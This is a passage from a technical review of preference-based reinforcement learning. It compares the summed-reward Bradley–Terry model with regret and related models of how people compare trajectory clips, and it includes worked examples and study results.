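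Their account comes closest in the literature to explaining why the formula succeeded, but it relies on simulated preferences generated from regret. It shows that a mismatch between the formula and people's preferences could have gone unnoticed, but not how often that happened.

### Was the sum simply cheaper?

The summed formula compares two 25-step clips by predicting a reward for each of the 50 steps, adding up the rewards in each clip, and subtracting one sum from the other. The trained model gives an ordinary reward for each step, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can use. Researchers trained agents on this reward with A2C, TRPO, PPO, SAC and a variant of DQfD without changing how they scored a clip.

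Regret takes far more computation than the sum. To calculate it, the learner must know how well the best possible agent would do under the current reward model, which changes with every training step. An Atari agent in 2017 needed 50 million steps to learn from one gradually improving reward model, so finding the best agent afresh for each update was impractical. When Knox and colleagues tested regret in 2022, they used an approximation and a reward with only six adjustable weights, and they still describe their method as slower and its loss as unstable. They nevertheless argue that the extra computation doesn't justify "staying within the local maximum of the partial return preference model". They point out that inverse reinforcement learning began with the same computationally demanding inner loop, and that much of the later research in that field went into reducing the computation.

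Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to naming simplicity as a cause. They write that the sum remains appealing because it is simpler to learn with and because so much research builds on it. All four had worked on the regret formula, so they had no reason to favor the sum. But their remark explains why people still used the sum in 2025, after the criticism, and is not direct evidence about the years before.

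Computing demands also explain only part of why few researchers questioned the sum. They were a good reason not to try regret before 2022, but discounting the steps of a clip takes only one extra multiplication per step. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had called discounting reasonable in a 2017 footnote, and Lee and colleagues used a discounted sum in their simulated teacher. Researchers could have put the same discount into the learner without faster computers.

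### What would a rival formula have gained?

Each new method had to beat the last one on similar tasks. PEBBLE was compared with a reimplementation of the 2017 method, and SURF was compared with PEBBLE, often using shared code. The synthetic teacher labeled preferences by summed reward, so a method that used a different formula was unlikely to win. A researcher who fitted regret to those labels would have been fitting the wrong model, and would probably have lost to PEBBLE for that reason alone. Methods that explored better or learned more from each label could win, and researchers published those.

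The choice of tasks also gave researchers little reason to question the sum. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues chose two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They deliberately used dense rewards, which give credit for progress at every step, to avoid the separate difficulty of exploring when rewards are rare. With dense rewards, the sum rarely leaves out what matters. If the thermostat lost one point per step for each degree between the room and 70°F, the clip that warms from 60 to 66 degrees would total −67 and the clip that cools to 56 would total −122. The sum would then favor the right clip, whereas the original reward left the two tied at 0.

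This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The comparisons and the dense rewards are documented, but the claim that they discouraged researchers from trying other formulas is an inference, since a researcher who tried one, got worse results and dropped it would have left no record.

### Did theory raise the alarm?

Theorists studying learning from comparisons started from the formula. In *Dueling RL* (2021), Aldo Pacchiano, Aadirupa Saha and Jonathan Lee assumed that choices between trajectories follow a logistic curve. This is a mild assumption for whole trajectories. Knox and colleagues show that the regret formula and the summed formula agree exactly when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. A theorist comparing whole episodes that start in the same state and involve no chance has little reason to question the sum.

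Chance does cause trouble, as an example from Knox and colleagues shows. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one either earns a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. But a person who judges outcomes without error prefers the prize to 0 and 0 to the loss whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her choices never reveal which action is better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two cases differ only in how often she makes a mistake. She would choose 0 over the prize about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11.

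Skalse and colleagues studied what such preferences can reveal in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). According to Knox and colleagues, the paper changed the problem so that people compare distributions of trajectories. This is a sensible way to handle luck, but it still sums rewards.

Researchers also knew from the start that comparisons leave a constant in the rewards undetermined. The 2017 paper, *PEBBLE* and the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons, all acknowledged this flaw and kept the formula. Theory probably did little to protect the sum before 2022, since *Dueling RL* appeared only in late 2021, but neither theory nor experiments had supplied an objection to it.

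### One score for a whole response

The most visible use of the method gave researchers no reason to question it. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Lambert calls this the earliest work of its kind and notes that it closely resembles current practice. Three of the paper's eight authors, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had worked on the 2017 system. Other groups then used the method for summarising, following instructions, answering questions with a web browser and general dialogue.

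In this setting a person compares two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each response a single score. As Lambert explains, the prompt and the response make up a complete episode, and the response doesn't determine the next prompt. The clip has one step, and the formula shrinks to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)).

There is nothing to add up, so the per-step and equal-weight assumptions no longer say anything. Only the choice-noise assumption remains.

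Replacing the sum with regret would not change the formula either. The regret of a response is the best score available for its prompt minus the response's own score. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the best score cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also say that single-step training removes the differences between models of preference.

A language model writes its response one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the training algorithm often treats each token as an action. But in the arrangement that Knox and colleagues describe, the model receives a reward of 0 for every token until the last, and then the score for the whole response. The reward model never has to divide that score among the tokens, the task that causes the difficulty with clips.

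Conversations are more complicated, because a chatbot that asks a clarifying question may get a high score from a person who expects a better answer on the next turn. A score that includes that expectation is closer to an advantage than to a reward, so adding scores over the turns would count the value of later turns twice. Developers avoided this problem by training on each response as if nothing followed it. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision in the systems they examined. They also show that it is the right decision if people judge by regret, and that the program would be the same whether the score is read as a reward or as an advantage.

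Language models can explain why few researchers questioned the sum for only part of the period. They did not affect the choices of 2017 and 2018, and researchers training robots with PEBBLE and SURF still compared clips of 50 or 60 steps. Work on text probably drew attention and talent away from the one setting where the sum could go wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, comparisons over several turns of conversation are still not widely used in training.

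## What happened when the sum was tested against people's choices?

In 2022, Knox and colleagues taught people the exact rewards of a small game and then asked them to compare clips from it, which earlier work had not done. Because the researchers knew what each person was supposed to value, they could test how people combined the rewards when choosing. The sum predicted choices better than chance, but regret predicted them better still. Agents trained with the summed formula could still learn the task, though they needed more labels.

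### Counting mistakes instead of rewards

Regret measures how much return the actions in a clip gave away. V(s) is the value of state s, as before, and Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a clip is

regret(clip) = sum over its steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)].

A best action adds 0 and any other action adds a positive amount. Knox and colleagues keep the logistic curve and use regret as the clip's score:

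P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

Like the sum, this formula adds up one number per step with equal weights, and it keeps the assumption about noise.

In a deterministic environment, a clip's regret is V(first state) − V(last state) − S(clip), the negative of the clip's full effect on the return.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The rewards used here are invented. A scrape gets −5, a crash gets −100, and everything else gets 0.

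| Clip | Sum of rewards | V(first state) | V(last state) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The summed formula gives the car that heads for the wall a 99.3% chance of being preferred. Under the regret formula, the car that escapes is almost certain to be preferred, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose it too. The two formulas agree when nothing is random, both clips start in the same state, and both run to the end of the episode.

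The regret model assumes that people can recognise good play, which is less likely when they know little about the task. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than the luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues think people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is put.

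### What the sum can't recover

Knox and colleagues also asked whether the sum would be a good rule for people to follow. Suppose that people did judge by the sum and compared every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely often. The answers should then determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that this can fail in three settings:

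- People never make mistakes, so their answers reveal which sum is larger but not by how much.
- Episodes can end at different times, so a constant added to every reward changes the best policy but none of the choices.
- Clips last a single step, so the choices carry no information about how strongly to discount later rewards.

Error-free answers were uninformative about the gamble in the previous section, and they can be just as uninformative when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a building at once for a penalty of 10, or reach another exit in two steps that each carry a smaller penalty. If each step's penalty is 4, the two-step route totals 8 and is better. If each is 6, it totals 12 and is worse. A person who compares single steps without error prefers the step with the smaller penalty to the immediate exit in both cases, so her answers can't show which route is best.

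Choices based on regret avoid all three problems, whether or not people make mistakes. The clips with zero regret always rank highest, and they contain exactly the best actions. But this proof assumes unlimited answers from people who judge by regret. It shows that judging by regret would make people's answers more informative, but not that people judge this way.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

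Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find out how people actually answer. The workers watched a van make deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracted 1 point on a white road and 2 on a brick one. Some squares held a coin, which added 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracted 1. The episode ended when the van reached its destination and gained 50 points, or hit a sheep and lost 50.

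The workers learned these amounts as dollars by driving the van around practice maps, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths. The researchers discarded the answers of people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Because the group knew the true rewards, it could calculate each path's sum and regret. It fitted only one number for each formula, a scale that sets how often people choose the worse path. The table shows the average loss on answers the group held back from fitting. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the formula gave to the choice people made.

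| Formula | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret improves on a coin toss by 0.12 and the sum by 0.07. The difference favours regret, but neither formula predicts individual answers well.

A second test doesn't depend on the logistic curve. The group took pairs of paths whose sums differed by the same amount and checked whether people also cared about how much the van's prospects had improved from start to end. They did, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. This is the most direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip.

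The researchers had a stake in the result because they were proposing regret, although they put their own formula at a disadvantage by deliberately choosing a game in which people would find it hard to work out the best path. The destination stayed in one place on a small map, so the workers could easily see where a path was leading. Christiano and colleagues had told their contractors to ignore what came before and after a clip, but these workers got no such instruction. The result shows that the sum describes people's untrained judgments poorly, but it is weaker evidence about labels collected under the 2017 instructions.

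### More labels made up the difference

Knox and colleagues then used each formula to fit a reward to the workers' answers, computed the best policy for that reward, and scored the policy with the true rewards. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best one scores 1.

With training sets of 181 or more labels, both formulas always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret formula's were nearly always slightly better. With 18 to 91 labels, the regret formula produced near-optimal policies more often. The difference in average return was statistically significant except in the smallest training sets.

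This comparison included a second batch of preferences that the group had collected solely to improve the summed formula's results. Without that batch, the policies learned with the sum did worse than choosing actions at random.

Regret also did better when each formula was trained on choices that followed its own rule exactly. Across 100 randomly generated maps, regret led to near-optimal policies more often at every size of training set. So even if people had judged perfectly by the sum, their choices would have been less useful for learning a good policy.

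These results come from small grids. In 2023, Kim and colleagues still described regret as a model tested in simple grid worlds, and they left combining it with their own approach to later work.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the 2022 findings to synthetic teachers. Its teacher compares whole trajectories rather than segments, because labels based on segments' summed rewards don't match human judgments. Over a whole trajectory the sum includes every reward, but it is harder to work out which steps deserve the credit.

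### Counting the future without counting mistakes

In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model between the sum and regret, called the *bootstrapped return*. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses this model. It adds the rewards inside a clip to the value the person expects from the clip's last state, and leaves out the value of the first state. The table compares the formulas on the three thermostat clips, assuming that the person's expectations are correct.

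| Formula | Heater on, 60 to 66 degrees | Heater off, 60 to 56 degrees | Heater off, 72 to 68 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bootstrapped return | 87 | 71 | 100 |
| Negative regret | 0 | −16 | 0 |

Both alternatives rank the warming clip above the one that cools from 60 degrees, which the sum can't do. The bootstrapped return ranks the last clip above the warming clip because the room in the last clip is already comfortable, while regret ranks the two equally because neither thermostat has made a mistake. If people choose by the bootstrapped return and the learner fits a plain sum, the learned reward will probably mix how much people value a state with what they expect that state to lead to.

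*SP3O* takes a similar position between the sum and regret. It assumes that people can guess what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does now, whereas regret requires them to know what the best possible agent would do. The first is easier, and a person who has watched several clips of the same agent can plausibly do it.

### When the order of events matters

The 2022 study tested which quantity people add up, but not whether the steps of a clip can be judged separately. Suppose a character picks up a key and then reaches a door in one clip, and does the same things in the opposite order in another. If the screen doesn't show whether the character is holding the key, a reward model that scores each step alone must give both clips the same sum. However long it is trained, it will predict a 50% chance that a person prefers the first clip, although a person would choose that one.

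In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), Early and colleagues model *non-Markovian* rewards, which can depend on earlier events as well as the current step. They use multiple-instance learning, a technique for data in which one label covers a whole group of items, here the steps of a trajectory. Because the method learns from these trajectory labels, it is more relevant to what a reward model can represent than to how people choose between two clips.

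The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues does learn from pairs of clips. *PEARL* (2023) writes out its formula, in which a clip's score is

w(1) · r̂(step 1) + w(2) · r̂(steps 1 to 2) + … + w(k) · r̂(steps 1 to k).

Each weight depends on the whole clip, including later steps. The weights come from *self-attention*, in which a network compares every step with every other and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1.

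Suppose that in one clip a robot gets a reward of 1 at each of three steps and −2 when it falls on the fourth, and that the rewards in the other clip are all 0. The plain sum for the first clip is 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. If the four steps are instead weighted 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the sum is −1.1 and the chance drops to 25%.

The weights matter only because they depend on the rest of the clip, which makes them another way for context to affect how much a step counts. If a fall always had the same weight, the network could include that weight in the fall's reward, and the plain sum would fit just as well.

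The weights also create a mismatch, because they are used to fit the labels but not to train the agent. Kim and colleagues list using them in reinforcement learning as future work. In the example, an agent trained on the unweighted rewards would get a total of 1 for the clip with the fall, although the model predicts that people will reject that clip.

Kim and colleagues report that their model significantly outperformed earlier ones in simulated navigation, walking and object handling, and that its weights identified the events that decided people's choices. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives partial support for rewards that depend on history. It compared several reward models trained on crowdsourced human labels. In walking and running tasks where the data ranged from near-random to skilled behaviour, the models that scored each step alone levelled off at lower scores. Yuan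 and colleagues explain that a burst of speed can look good in isolation and still lead to a fall. But no method did best on every task, and the ranking varied a lot.

### Learning the policy without a reward

If people judge by regret, fitting the summed formula yields advantages, as the previous section explained. Knox and colleagues point out that an agent can then take the action with the highest score, without reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action it takes.

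Knox and colleagues suggest a partial fix for those who prefer to treat the scores as rewards. When a clip reaches the end of an episode, the learner fills the remaining steps with a final state that earns 0. Comparisons that include these steps help set the constant that clips of equal length otherwise leave undetermined. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0, its correct value under regret, but not all the way. The paper's text contradicts one of its captions about which kind of agent benefits.

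Hejna and colleagues removed the scoring network as well. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) starts from an idea in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. The best policy there gives each action a probability of

π(a | s) = exp(A(s, a) / α),

where A is the action's advantage, measured with the bonus included, and α sets the size of the bonus. Taking logarithms gives A = α · log π. The method can therefore replace the advantages in the regret formula with the policy's own log-probabilities:

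P(A preferred to B) = σ(α · [sum of log π over A's actions − sum of log π over B's actions]).

Suppose α is 1 and the current policy turns the heater on 60% of the time in a cold room. The ten steps of the warming clip score 10 · log 0.6 = −5.1, and the ten with the heater off score 10 · log 0.4 = −9.2. The formula gives the warming clip a 98% chance of being preferred. If the person chooses it, training makes the policy turn the heater on more often. The policy learns directly from the comparisons, much as an image classifier learns from labelled pictures.

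This approach avoids the computationally heavy search for the best possible agent, which had made regret hard to use. It also rules out an arbitrary constant, since the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues call the approach far more efficient than learning a reward and then training an agent on it.

Contrastive Preference Learning can be useful even if its regret model is inexact, but the case for it rests partly on the 2022 evidence that regret describes people's choices better than summed reward does. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) cites that criticism of reward-based preferences as a reason to build on the method.

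*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) also uses the policy's log-probabilities, but adds exploration and can learn from ordinary rewards as well as preferences. Its agent matched or beat SAC on six simulated control tasks. The comparisons in that test came from the agent's own estimates of future reward, so the results don't show how well the formula describes people's choices.

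### Changing the people instead of the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still see the appeal of the sum, which is simpler and better established. They argue that a developer might prefer a formula that is easier to compute or has better guarantees over one that describes everyone perfectly. They therefore tested whether people can learn to answer as a chosen formula predicts.

Their experiments used the delivery game. The earlier results for people who saw or practised the partial return are part of a larger set. In the table, each intervention has its own control group. The last column compares agents trained on the intervention group's answers with agents trained on the control group's answers, using the target formula for both.

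| Intervention | Target formula | People (treated / control) | Closer fit to the target? | Better agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number beside each path | Sum | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number beside each path | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Teach people to calculate it | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
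| Teach it in one game, test in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Yes |
| Reword the question | Sum | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

The questions differed only slightly in wording. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to elicit preferences based on summed reward asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the one meant to elicit preferences based on regret asked which path reflected better decision-making.

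Agents performed poorly when they were trained on the choices of people who had been taught to compare sums of reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the reward information that such choices leave out. This may be an example of the problem with error-free answers, since a learner can use people's mistakes to infer how far apart two sums are, and practice probably removed some of those mistakes.

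Regret was harder to teach than the sum, and training people in it made no measurable difference to how well they followed it in a second game. They also reported more trouble concentrating than people trained in the sum. But there was less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices in that game already fitted regret better than the choices of people trained in the sum fitted the sum. This finding agrees with the 2022 study, though some of the same researchers worked on both.

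A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, which separates good decisions from good luck. In this experiment, rewording the question had no significant effect on how well people followed the intended formula. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where a path ended up, but it shifted answers significantly towards regret.

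These interventions are most convincing as a way to collect better labels for a known formula. Most groups had only nine or ten people, and everyone knew the exact rewards in advance, whereas on a real task the comparisons are supposed to reveal them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of judgment, since one can show that winning a lottery is better than losing and the other that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

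### Where practice stood in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continued to use the summed formula after these criticisms, often while changing something else. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) teach an agent many different behaviours at once. The agent's reward combines a bonus for variety with a reward learned from comparisons using the same formula as PEBBLE. A program that knows the true reward supplies most of the preferences, but the researchers also test the method with real human feedback.

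Yuan and colleagues keep the sum but question whether one reward model can represent many people. Crowdsourced annotators disagree with each other, and the same person may judge a pair differently on another day. Their method trains four sets of reward predictions, called experts, and a small network weights them for each clip. If two experts give a clip sums of 4 and −2 and the network weights them 75% and 25%, the clip's score is 2.5. The weights are the same for every step, so the score is still the sum of the mixed rewards. Those rewards depend on earlier steps, so the method drops the per-step assumption.

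Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, extend the formula from pairs to rankings. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The best item comes from the whole set, the next best from what remains, and so on. If three clips have sums of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is

[e² / (e² + e + 1)] · [e / (e + 1)] = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

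With two clips, this is the Bradley–Terry rule. In the experiments, a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, ranks three to five images of a robot arm by how far the task has progressed. Each item is a single image, so there is nothing to sum, as in most language-model training. The best configuration reached an average success rate of 86% on three simulated tasks. This result supports using rankings as a source of labels, but the experiments don't test summing over a clip.

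*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people to choose between clips and record the reasons for their preference. The model learns to predict those reasons along with a reward for each step. It still combines the per-step rewards into a score for each clip, which goes into the Bradley–Terry rule.

Other recent work treats the choice of formula as open. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) presents the sum and regret as alternative models of preference. *SP3O* uses no reward model, and Taranovic and colleagues update the policy on whole segments, so it no longer has to rely on the network's estimate for any single step.
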